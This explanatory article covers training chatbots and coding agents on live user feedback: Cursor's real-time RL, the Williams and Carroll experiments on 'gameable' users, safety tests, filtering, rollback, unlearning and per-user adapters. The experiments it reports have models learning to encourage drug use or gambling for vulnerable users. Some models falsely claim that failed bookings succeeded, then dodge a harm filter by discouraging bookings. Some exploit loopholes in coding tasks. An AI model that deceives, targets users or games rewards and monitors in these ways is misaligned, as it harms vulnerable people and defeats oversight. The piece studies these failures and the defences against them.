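Cursor used hints in a similar way to train Composer 2.5, which it released in May 2026. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, that one error among hundreds of successful calls barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a reminder of the available tools at the point of the mistake and, for that turn only, trains the model to respond without the reminder as it would with it. It combines this with the usual reward for the whole task. Cursor didn't mention the five-hour cycle in its announcement, so it is unclear whether Composer 2.5 also learned from live use.

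Grok 4.5, which Cursor and SpaceXAI released in July, was trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how developers work with agents. This is pooled learning, but the announcement describes reinforcement learning only in constructed environments and gives no schedule for updates from live use. Cursor kept Composer 2.5 available and promised more models of that size.

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, and the product became Grok Build on 30 November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). It is unclear from these announcements whether real-time RL continues. Others can try a version of it with open-source software. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* explains how to train a code-completion model on users' acceptances and rejections, then release it only if an A/B test shows a higher acceptance rate.

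In March, Cursor was also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. Each version would learn from a narrower group of users, so one company's habits would no longer shape the code another company receives. But each would also have fewer users to average over, and the method already needs large batches to make progress.

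## When training on feedback harms a minority of users

A shared model's answers depend on what a person writes and on any notes the product keeps about that person, so training can change how the model treats one group while barely changing its answers to everyone else. After an update, GPT-4o flattered users in general, and people noticed within days. If a model misled only one user in fifty, its average ratings could look fine for much longer.

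In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could produce a model that harms a minority of users. They call a user gameable if a model can get positive feedback from that user by harmful means, such as lying or encouraging an addiction. Their experiments used simulated users and fairly small models. Later studies have supported some of the findings and complicated others.

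### The simulated settings

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They had another AI model write about 130,000 opening situations. A typical round of training had four steps:

1. The model held 160 conversations, each from a different opening.
2. A second model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10.
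3. The 10 best-rated conversations counted as thumbs up and the 10 worst-rated as thumbs down.
4. Training with KTO on these 20 conversations produced a new checkpoint, which held the next round of conversations.

This imitates a company that repeatedly releases a model, collects ratings and retrains it. At first, every simulated user was gameable. The model learned something different in each of four settings:

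- **Therapy-style talk.** Users described a problem such as gambling, theft or drug use and wanted support for continuing. The model learned to encourage them, and in one case suggested how a pharmacist could steal medicine to pay for lottery tickets without anyone noticing.
- **Booking help.** The model tried to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. At other times it tried to talk users out of booking, or carried on as if it had never tried.
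- **Advice on actions.** Users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking or skipping medication. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead.
- **Political questions.** The model learned to agree strongly with whatever views a user's question implied, however extreme.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights.

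The assumption that every user is gameable is reasonable for booking, because no user could check the claim at the time, but much less reasonable for therapy, where many people would prefer an uncomfortable truth. The advice setting is also artificial, because simulated users who took the risk had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly.

### When only 2% of users are gameable

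For the therapy setting, the researchers therefore added users who gave higher ratings to appropriate advice. Before each conversation, the model received notes about the user. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the other users as people who made their own decisions.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour mainly in conversations with those users. It treated the other 98% much as it had before training. In a post with the paper's title, the researchers add that gameable users fared almost equally badly whatever their share of the population.

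In one example, from a version with 10% gameable users, a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether to take a little to stay awake at work. The model told him to take it when his notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot. When the researchers changed only those character traits, it warned him about relapsing and offered to explore other ways to get through the week.

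The researchers also asked the model to write out its reasoning before answering. With the first set of notes, it wrote that validating the man's beliefs would keep him coming back and help him feel worthy and hopeful. The written reasoning usually presented harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its answers, but a developer who searched it for openly bad intentions would miss many cases.

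A note describing a user as gullible is an unusually clear cue, so the researchers tried others. In one test, gameable users liked red and the rest liked blue, and the model learned to target the red group even faster. The model therefore doesn't need to recognize vulnerability, because it can use any detail that reliably predicts the ratings. Another test had no notes, and the opening messages revealed little about the users. The model struggled to tell users apart after one message but could do so after two.

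### Why targeting earns the most reward

An example with invented ratings shows why training favours this behaviour. Suppose a gameable user gives an encouraging answer 9 and a candid one 4, while any other user gives them 3 and 8. If g is the gameable share of users, then

average reward = g × rating from gameable users + (1 − g) × rating from other users

With g at 2%, the model could answer in three ways.

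| How the model answers | Gameable users' rating | Other users' rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidly to everyone | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Encouragingly to everyone | 9 | 3 | 3.12 |
| Encouragingly only to gameable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

If the model can tell the groups apart, it can raise the gameable users' ratings without lowering anyone else's. Targeting them therefore gives the highest average rating for any g above zero. The gain here is only 0.1 points, which a company watching average ratings could easily mistake for a small improvement in quality.

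The researchers' post argues that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share, as in the experiments on deliberate poisoning. Training only on extreme ratings can also magnify a minority's influence. When g is 2%, about 3 of the 160 conversations in a round involve gameable users. If all 3 are among the 20 selected, they make up 15% of the training examples.

Targeting is harder when the cues are unreliable. With the ratings above, an encouraging answer raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If half of users are gameable, any cue that is more common among them than among other users is enough. If only 2% are, the cue has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest.

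This limits what the tests of other cues show, because they used equal numbers of gameable and other users. In one test, conversations with both groups opened identically, so the model had to work out who was gameable as it went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. With this many errors, targeting probably would not have increased the model's overall reward if only 2% of users had been gameable. The result with 2% gameable users comes from the version with explicit notes.

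### Why standard tests missed the harm

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. In one sycophancy test, the model answers quiz questions with and without a hint about which answer the user believes. In another, it gives feedback on a poem, argument or piece of mathematics, to see whether it is kinder when users say they wrote the work. In the toxicity test, the model finishes 400 sentences, 25 times each.

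When all users were gameable, the models trained on therapy-style talk and political questions scored slightly worse on these tests. The model that learned to lie about bookings showed no change, and the one that gave harmful advice on actions scored as less sycophantic than before. When 2% of the therapy users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

One would expect this from a model that behaves badly only when it sees certain cues, because the test questions don't contain those cues. A commenter on the researchers' post suggested adding a gameable user's notes to the test questions. The researchers expected this to make the scores much worse, but hadn't yet tried it. A developer would also need to know which notes to add, and few would think to include a user's favourite colour.

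Real conversations contain cues that a developer might not think of. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes OpenAI's method of replaying recent conversations with a new model. But OpenAI says the method covers only risks that occur above a certain rate. If 2% of users were gameable and 5% of their conversations concerned something dangerous, a sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about 10 relevant ones.

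### Safety data and filtering

The researchers first tried to prevent the harm by adding standard safety examples to every round of training. This helped little in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the models' scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests could have concluded that the problem was solved.

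The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, check the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a written list of principles, or a five-point harm scale, and they also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was clearly the best and none solved the problem.

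The filter caught most of the harmful conversations in therapy-style talk and political questions. By the end of the therapy training it was rejecting nearly all of them, yet the model had still learned to encourage harm. According to the researchers' post, the model could learn from the conversations that remained. Suppose the filter removes replies rated above 2 for harm, and a reply rated 1.9 pleases the user more than one rated 1.2. Training then favours slightly more harmful replies, and this shift can continue past 2. The original model's replies in this setting were already rated about 2, so a much stricter filter would have removed many ordinary replies.

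The filter often missed the harm in booking help and advice on actions. For booking help, it had access to the failed tool calls, and its instructions classed hiding an error from the user as deceptive. It stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. In a talk on the work, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll gives the example of a user who wanted tickets to an international film festival. The model replied that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggested starting with a shorter film. Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole. If the ratings still reward deception, each filter may only lead to deception that is harder to detect.

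Filtering can work when developers can identify the bad examples. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers removed every example in which a model had exploited a loophole in a programming task, then trained a 7-billion-weight model on the rest. That model hardly ever exploited the loophole during later reinforcement learning. However, the researchers were removing a clear kind of cheating from examples for the model to imitate, whereas the ratings in the therapy setting kept rewarding the harmful behaviour.

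*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) addresses the harder case in which a monitor catches only some of the cheating. The method tries to confine the unwanted behaviour to a part of the network that developers can remove. The researchers tested it on toy tasks designed so that penalising the detected cheating would not stop the rest. On one of these, an addition task, the trained model still cheated about 60% of the time when the researchers swapped the cases the monitor could and couldn't catch. The model had only 135 million weights, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would work on a chatbot.

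A company could also use the judge model to block harmful replies before users see them. This should prevent much of the harm in therapy-style conversations, where the judge detected most of it, but not the subtle steering in booking help.

### How much the simulation proves

The main objection to these experiments is that AI models played the users and supplied the ratings. Real people are less consistent, and most never rate anything. The researchers also chose which users would reward harmful answers and, in the main experiment, described those users to the model in its notes.

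Williams and colleagues reply that their simulated feedback only has to be realistic for a small minority. People sometimes reward answers that confirm their biases, feel good in the short term or hide a mistake. The researchers wanted to show that this kind of training can produce targeted harm, not to estimate how often it happens. Repeatedly releasing such models to real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on feedback made models better at misleading real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

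This is a good reply to the claim that gameable users don't exist, but the harm would also require enough ratings from those users, cues that reliably set them apart, and a reward that follows their ratings closely. Meta's chatbots and GPT-4o were trained on users' approval combined with other rewards, which can penalize a harmful answer even when the user likes it. The experiments are strong evidence that training directly on ratings can go wrong in this way, but weak evidence about how often it has happened in real products.

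Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. This suggests a link, but nobody has shown that the training caused those replies.

Paid annotators can be misled too, but a model usually has no information about the individual annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A chatbot that stores information about its users can learn which tricks work on which users.

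### Later tests on more models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated three of the settings with 11 models of 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights. Half the users were gameable. They measured targeting by having a separate AI judge score how harmful the replies were, then comparing the scores for gameable users with those for the rest.

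The effect of model size is given as a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Larger models targeted gameable users less in therapy-style talk (−0.84), but more in advice on actions (0.81) and political questions (0.72). The differences are large, though 11 models is a small sample.

To find out why, the researchers changed the advice setting step by step. When they told the model it was a therapist, larger models no longer did more harm than smaller ones. When they also described vulnerable users explicitly and removed differences in writing style, the results came close to those from therapy-style conversations. Larger models seem to respond more cautiously to explicit warnings, but are also better at detecting and exploiting subtle signs that a user wants approval.

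Safety training made a difference too. In therapy-style talk, two 7-billion-weight models without safety training targeted gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size did little or no harm. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that their training method helped preserve this protection. The method compares five replies to the same message, so it can reinforce only behaviour that the model already produces fairly often. The 2024 experiments instead picked the best-rated 10 of 160 conversations, which gives a rare harmful reply a better chance of entering the training data.

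Most of the safety tests in the study did not predict which models would end up targeting users. A sycophancy test did predict this in the advice setting, where models that scored as safer before training targeted users less (a correlation of −0.87), but it had no significant predictive value in the other two settings. The models' replies before training were not much help either. Three models initially replied no differently to the two groups of users, but one of them ended up targeting gameable users more than the two smallest models in its family did.

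This study confirms that the problem isn't limited to one model or training method and isn't inevitable. It doesn't test the claim about a 2% minority, and its users were simulated too. Some models improved their ratings without doing much harm, partly because harmless replies, such as questions to the user, could also earn high ratings.

### What real users reward

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and 0.076% carried a severe risk that Claude would distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 that showed severe vulnerability and 76,000 that carried a severe risk of distortion.

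The researchers also searched more than 500,000 user-rated conversations for cases where Claude might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over their personal decisions. All three kinds got a higher share of thumbs up than average, and conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief also got above-average ratings. Ratings were substantially lower when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that went against their own values, which many said they regretted. Ratings can therefore reveal harm when users notice it, but may otherwise reward it.

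This is the incentive that the 2024 experiments assumed, but here it came from real people. It isn't evidence that training made Claude target anyone. The classifiers could be wrong, and the data don't show how the same users would have rated a different answer. Vulnerable users also aren't necessarily gameable.

The study also tested whether a reward model would pass this preference on. The researchers used 360 invented prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, generated up to 32 replies to each, and selected the one the reward model scored highest. This didn't substantially change the rate of harmful answers. The reward model had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, so it didn't simply copy what users like, but it didn't reliably reject harmful answers either.

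A reward model trained directly on users' reactions can depend heavily on context. Nie and colleagues found that the balance of positive and negative ratings varied widely between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. Their reward models could predict ratings partly from the kind of conversation instead of the reply itself, and they gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had been earlier. This shows that real ratings teach reward models to use cues about the situation, but it isn't targeting, because using those cues doesn't by itself favour a harmful reply over a safe one.

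### Asking for feedback after the outcome

A developer could reduce a model's incentive to deceive by collecting ratings later. A user who believes a chatbot's false claim to have booked a table will give it a thumbs up, but won't after arriving at the restaurant and finding no reservation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with simulated outcomes. During training, an AI model playing the customer talked to a shopping chatbot and decided what to buy. It rated the chatbot only after learning whether the product met its needs.

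They compared this with training on immediate ratings in an experiment with 200 real people. Participants had to buy a product with a particular feature, such as a screen with 8K resolution, and relied on the chatbot for the details. A purchase without the feature scored −1 for usefulness, and no purchase scored 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option.

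| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants liked the two chatbots about equally at first, so a company that looked only at immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

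These differences are large and come from real people's decisions, although simulated customers supplied the ratings for training. Everyone in the experiment lacked the same information, so there was no gameable minority. The experiment is therefore better evidence about problems like the false booking than about encouraging an addiction. A shopper can quickly find out whether a screen has 8K resolution, but the effects of bad personal advice may take months to appear, and some people may never connect them with the chatbot.

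Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes help even if they are sometimes wrong. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by making false promises. But if the simulation failed to predict that encouraging someone to gamble would end badly, training could still reward that advice.

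## Testing, limiting and reversing a shared update

Better feedback makes a harmful update less likely, but the developer still has to decide whether to release each candidate checkpoint to everybody, to some users or to nobody. It can also withdraw a checkpoint after release. These decisions depend on noticing that something is wrong, which is hard when an update harms only a small group.

### How many users a test needs

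Suppose the current model behaves harmfully towards 1% of its users. A candidate does so towards 11% of a vulnerable group and treats everyone else as before. If the group makes up 2% of users, as in the experiment on gameable users, the overall rate rises only to

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 11% = 1.2%

The number of users that an A/B test needs for each model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

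where p₁ and p₂ are the rates of harm under the current model and the candidate. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests in which the two models are equally harmful (5% significance). The value 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power). The results are:

- **Testing all users:** 7.84 × (0.00990 + 0.01186) / 0.002² ≈ 42,600 per model
- **Testing only the vulnerable group:** 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0979) / 0.1² ≈ 85 per model

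The approximation is rough for groups as small as 85, and an exact test would need closer to 100 people per group. A random sample would need about 4,250 people per model to include 85 vulnerable ones, but that is only a tenth of 42,600.

A developer often won't know which group to examine, but can test many. Testing 1,000 possible groups requires a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, which raises the number of users needed in each group from 85 to about 260. Defining the right groups in advance is harder, because the detail that sets a group apart may be as unexpected as a favourite colour.

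With only 5,000 users per model, an A/B test would miss the rise from 1.0% to 1.2% about five times in six, so "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the candidate was safe. The figure of 42,600 users per model assumes that the company recognises every case of harm. If its grader identifies 80% of harmed users and wrongly flags 2% of the others, the test needs about 179,000 users per model.

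Live tests also harm some participants. Giving this candidate to 42,600 users would harm about 85 more people than the current model. Replaying old conversations, as OpenAI now does, avoids this. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) proposes another test, which compares a changed model with a baseline. The developer chooses how large a change to tolerate and can check the evidence as it comes in. The test detected changes in toxicity and translation quality with hundreds of prompts, far fewer than 42,600. But a change affecting 2% of users would be hard to detect unless enough prompts resembled those users' conversations.

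Frequent releases produce more false alarms. If a company runs 20 tests at 5% significance on a new checkpoint every five hours, it can expect two or three false warnings of increased harm a day. Engineers who see that many false warnings may begin to ignore them.

### Small losses across many releases

Suppose a company allows each checkpoint to score up to 0.1 percentage points lower than the previous one. After 100 releases, the model could be 10 points worse without failing a test. At Cursor's pace of one release every five hours, this would take about three weeks.

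Statisticians call this problem bio-creep, a term from trials in which each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for software that detects a disease, using two measures of accuracy. The approval rules allowed a loss of up to 5 points on one measure if the other improved. In one simulation, each version the manufacturer proposed was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. In another, the proposals improved for a while, then alternately got worse and better.

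The table gives the share of sick patients that the last approved version detected.

| Approval rule | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals improve, then fluctuate |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each proposed update only with the latest version allowed the software to get steadily worse. Comparing it with the first version prevented this, but the software could still lose most of its later gains. Comparing it with every approved version largely avoided both problems but delayed good updates. When the proposals improved quickly, this stricter rule gave an average detection rate of 75.3% over the whole period, against 77.1% for comparison with only the latest version.

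The simulations assumed that the company could learn the right diagnosis for each patient and that patients stayed much the same. In a further simulation, conditions changed so often that bad versions sometimes looked better than good ones. The final detection rate was 63% under the strict rule and 77% with no updates. Chatbot users' requests change too, so a developer should test old and new checkpoints on the same recent conversations instead of comparing a new score with one from last year. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts review the software thoroughly every couple of years.

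A fixed reference model can have its own faults. OpenAI's restored version of GPT-4o was already too flattering, so requiring the next model to be no worse would have allowed the flattery to continue. For serious harms, a developer also needs a limit that doesn't depend on any earlier model.

### Penalties for moving away from a reference model

Developers can also limit drift during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual goal as maximising

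average of [reward − β × log(p_new / p_ref)]

where p_new and p_ref are the probabilities that the new model and a reference model give to an answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the new model gives an answer a probability of 0.4 and the reference gives it 0.1, the logarithm is 1.39. With β at 0.1, the answer loses 0.14 points of reward. Averaged over the new model's answers, the logarithm is a measure of distance called KL divergence.

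How well this prevents drift depends on whether the reference stays fixed. As in the business-plan example, training in theory multiplies the odds of the better-rewarded answer by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward. Suppose the reward for a flattering answer is 0.02 higher than for a candid one, β is 0.1 and the reference model flatters 1% of the time. With a fixed reference, training raises flattery to about 1.2%, however many times the company repeats it. If each new release becomes the reference for the next, the odds grow by 22% each time, and after 20 releases the model flatters 36% of the time.

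The appendix to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same effect. If training fully converges in each round, the best possible model in the tenth round is the same as the one obtained with the original reference and a penalty a tenth as strong. In practice, moving the reference worked better than weakening the penalty. The paper attributes this to the model staying close to answers that the reward model scores accurately.

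NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that a fixed reference model can block useful changes, because the penalty for departing from it comes to dominate training. NVIDIA periodically replaced the reference with a recent checkpoint while training a small model on mathematics, code and puzzles, and one reset restored coding performance after a sharp drop. But software could check most of those answers. When the reward is users' approval, each reset can also let a hidden bias grow further, so the developer should keep testing against older checkpoints.

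Keeping an updated model close to the starting model may also protect its other skills. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measured how much models forgot when they learned a new task. Distance from the starting model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in language models. A developer can measure this distance without knowing which old skills are at risk. However, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between distance and forgetting, which would explain about 27% of the variation. Distance is a useful warning sign, but it can't replace tests of the skills themselves.

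The penalty also gives a minority little protection. If harmful replies to the vulnerable 2% of users rise from 1% to 11%, the distance for those users is about 0.17, counting each reply only as harmful or harmless. Averaged over all users, it is only 0.0034. With β at 0.1, a gain of less than a thousandth of a point in average reward would outweigh the penalty.

### What rollback restores

After a rollback, all new answers come from the earlier checkpoint. This removes whatever the faulty version had learned, along with any improvements made since that checkpoint. The company can't simply repeat the good updates on the restored model. The data for those updates came from later checkpoints, some of which had the fault, so it would no longer be on-policy.

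People may also have acted on the faulty model's advice. Someone who stopped taking medication because of it won't learn that the advice was wrong unless the company contacts them, which requires a record of who received which version. Insecure code that an agent wrote stays in customers' programs until someone finds it.

The fault can also remain inside the company. Its database still holds users' ratings of the bad answers, and a reward model trained on those ratings will give high scores to similar answers. If engineers restore the chatbot but keep using that reward model, the next update may bring the fault back. Notes that the faulty version wrote about users can also influence the restored one. A successor may already be in training, as GPT-5.5 was when OpenAI learned why its models kept mentioning goblins.

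To prevent this, the company has to record which checkpoint produced each conversation, rating and note, so that it can set aside everything from the faulty period, even though some of that data will be good.

### Tracing a behaviour to its data

For each release, a developer needs to record the starting checkpoint, the training examples and who supplied them, the filters and reward model, the training settings and the test results. If a fault appeared suddenly and persisted, engineers can use saved checkpoints to find the release that introduced it. They test the middle checkpoint, discard half the candidates and repeat, which takes about seven tests for 100 releases. If the fault grew slowly over several releases, there is no single release to find.

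Finding the responsible examples within a release is harder. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to trace a bad answer to training examples in models trained on comparisons between answers. The reward model represents each answer as a list of numbers, and the method represents each comparison as the preferred answer's list minus the rejected one's. It then looks for a small set of comparisons close to the bad answer, with a weighted average that matches it as nearly as possible. These comparisons probably taught the reward model to score the bad answer highly.

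The method next trains the reward model to forget those comparisons, then adjusts the chatbot using the revised scores. It can't remove the comparisons from the chatbot directly, because each one ranks two answers and the chatbot writes only one. Liu, Xu and colleagues report that the method improves models trained on human feedback.

Training examples that resemble a fault may not have caused it, so to confirm the cause, a developer would have to retrain without them and see whether the fault disappears. If the cause is a slight preference shared by millions of honest users, as with GPT-4o's flattery, removing any one person's ratings will have almost no effect.

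### Removing one person's contribution

European and Californian law gives users the right, in many cases, to have a company delete their data. Deleting a stored conversation is simple, but removing its influence on the model's weights is harder. The company can't just subtract the change that the user's data produced, because every later update started from weights that included that change.

According to *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the gold standard for removing a person's data from a model is to retrain it from scratch without that data. A company with saved checkpoints could restart from the last one before the data entered training. But if that was 30 days ago and the company releases a checkpoint every five hours, it would have to redo 144 updates. Even then, the later conversations it retrained on would have come from models that the person's data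 had influenced.

Faster methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust the finished model to make it forget. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They invented private details for 400 people, including postcodes and social insurance numbers, trained a model to memorise these details, and then applied each method to some of them.

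After one of these methods, the model typically answered direct questions about postcodes with nonsense. But the method had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the model's ranking, so the researchers could recover up to 97% of the supposedly forgotten postcodes by choosing the least likely letter or digit at each position. This required access to the model's internal probabilities, which ordinary chatbot users don't have, but anyone with a copy of the weights could do the same.

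Most unlearning methods also use the data they are supposed to remove. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) points out that the company then has to keep a person's data after receiving the deletion request. The paper proposes a method that lets the company delete the data immediately. Differential privacy, which Google uses for Gboard, limits each person's influence in advance, so there is less to remove.

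### Releasing an update in stages

Because an update is so hard to undo, developers have good reason to limit how many people receive it at first. A company can give a new checkpoint to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, checking the results at each stage. If a fault harms one user in 10,000, a release to 1% of 500 million users would harm about 500 people, compared with 50,000 in a full release. Even a release to about 30,000 users would have a 95% chance of including at least one affected person.

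Staged release takes time. Spending a week at each stage would make a five-hour training cycle impossible, and some harms take longer than a week to appear. Staged release also works only if the company measures the right thing, which OpenAI did not do in its A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update.

### Separate weights for each user

Another option is to store what each person teaches in a separate adapter, so that a false or malicious lesson affects only that person. *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this against a single adapter trained on many users' data. All the methods used the same 7-billion-weight model. The table gives average accuracy on three tasks, including predicting which tag a person would give a film.

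| Method | Typical users | Users unlike the training users |
|---|---|---|
| No further adaptation | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| One adapter trained on pooled data | 60.9% | 60.5% |
| A separately trained adapter for each user | 64.8% | 59.6% |
| WASP | 74.2% | 70.2% |

Private adapters did better than the pooled one for typical users but slightly worse for unusual ones. WASP did much better than both. It trains a shared network on many users, then uses that network to generate an adapter from each new user's history. Later feedback changes only that user's stored data and adapter. This requires 8.7 megabytes of storage per user, or about 7,800 terabytes for a service with 900 million users. On writing tasks, all four methods scored about the same.

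Much of what a private adapter learns is shared across users. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) examined adapters trained separately for different users and found that 32 shared directions of change, 0.8% of the number available, accounted for 54% to 68% of the size of other users' updates. The paper's system, LINEUP, therefore learns the shared parts once and trains only eight numbers for each new user, compared with 4.19 million for a private adapter. It also uses the person's history to choose among the shared parts, and it beat eight other methods on all six tasks tested. However, the eight numbers can only adjust corrections the system has already learned from other people.

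*Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured what a system loses when it stops learning from all its users together. The paper's system, TAP-PER, stores about 32,000 numbers per user. Updating only these numbers as new feedback arrived steadily improved the titles it wrote for researchers with long publication histories, but helped less with film tags, where each batch of feedback contained only a few examples. Updating the shared parts as well brought results within about a point of full retraining on both tasks. Without shared updates, users with no history start with the general model, and each user has to teach the system things that others have already taught it.

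Giving each user separate weights doesn't guarantee that deleting those weights removes all of the user's influence. TAP-PER trains its shared parts together with the first users' personal numbers, so deleting one of those users' numbers leaves some of their influence in the shared parts. In LINEUP, new users never change the shared parts, so a company can remove their influence by deleting their numbers and history.

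Separate weights also don't protect people from what they reward. If someone gives a thumbs-up to responses that encourage them to gamble, their private adapter can learn to encourage gambling, with no other users' ratings to counteract this. The company would also struggle to detect the problem, because a test that needs 85 people can't be run on an adapter with one user. An adapter shared by a whole organisation has more data and is easier to test, but one person's mistakes can affect their colleagues.

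### Frozen weights and stored lessons

A company can also leave the weights unchanged and store written lessons for the model to look up. *Learning on the Job* tested this on 97 simulated bank customer-service tasks. The agents attempted every task four times and could always search about 700 policy documents. After each attempt, they learned whether they had succeeded and wrote a lesson. In one version, they also saw the correct actions after a failure.

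| Model | No stored lessons | Success or failure only | Correct actions after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% |

These success rates are averages over all four attempts, including the first, when few lessons were available. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth. But it was less likely to repeat a success on the next attempt with corrections (65% of the time) than with verdicts alone (88%).

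The gains are large, but the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each condition only once. The feedback was always correct, unlike real users' feedback. Each task also came up four times, so the experiment tested whether agents got better at familiar problems, not whether they learned general skills.

Bad lessons are easier to remove from a separate store than from trained weights, but a model that relies on a store has to find the right lesson and follow it each time. In Dong and colleagues' Sokoban experiment, the model did better after training built the lessons into its weights.

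A shared store can still spread one person's mistake to everyone. Every agent connected to the memory system in *Learning on the Job* can read what the others have written, so a false lesson could reach other users without any training or new release. The system screens out malicious and low-quality lessons. It also merges similar lessons and writes new ones that generalise from groups of them, so a developer who deletes a false lesson also has to find and delete whatever the system derived from it.
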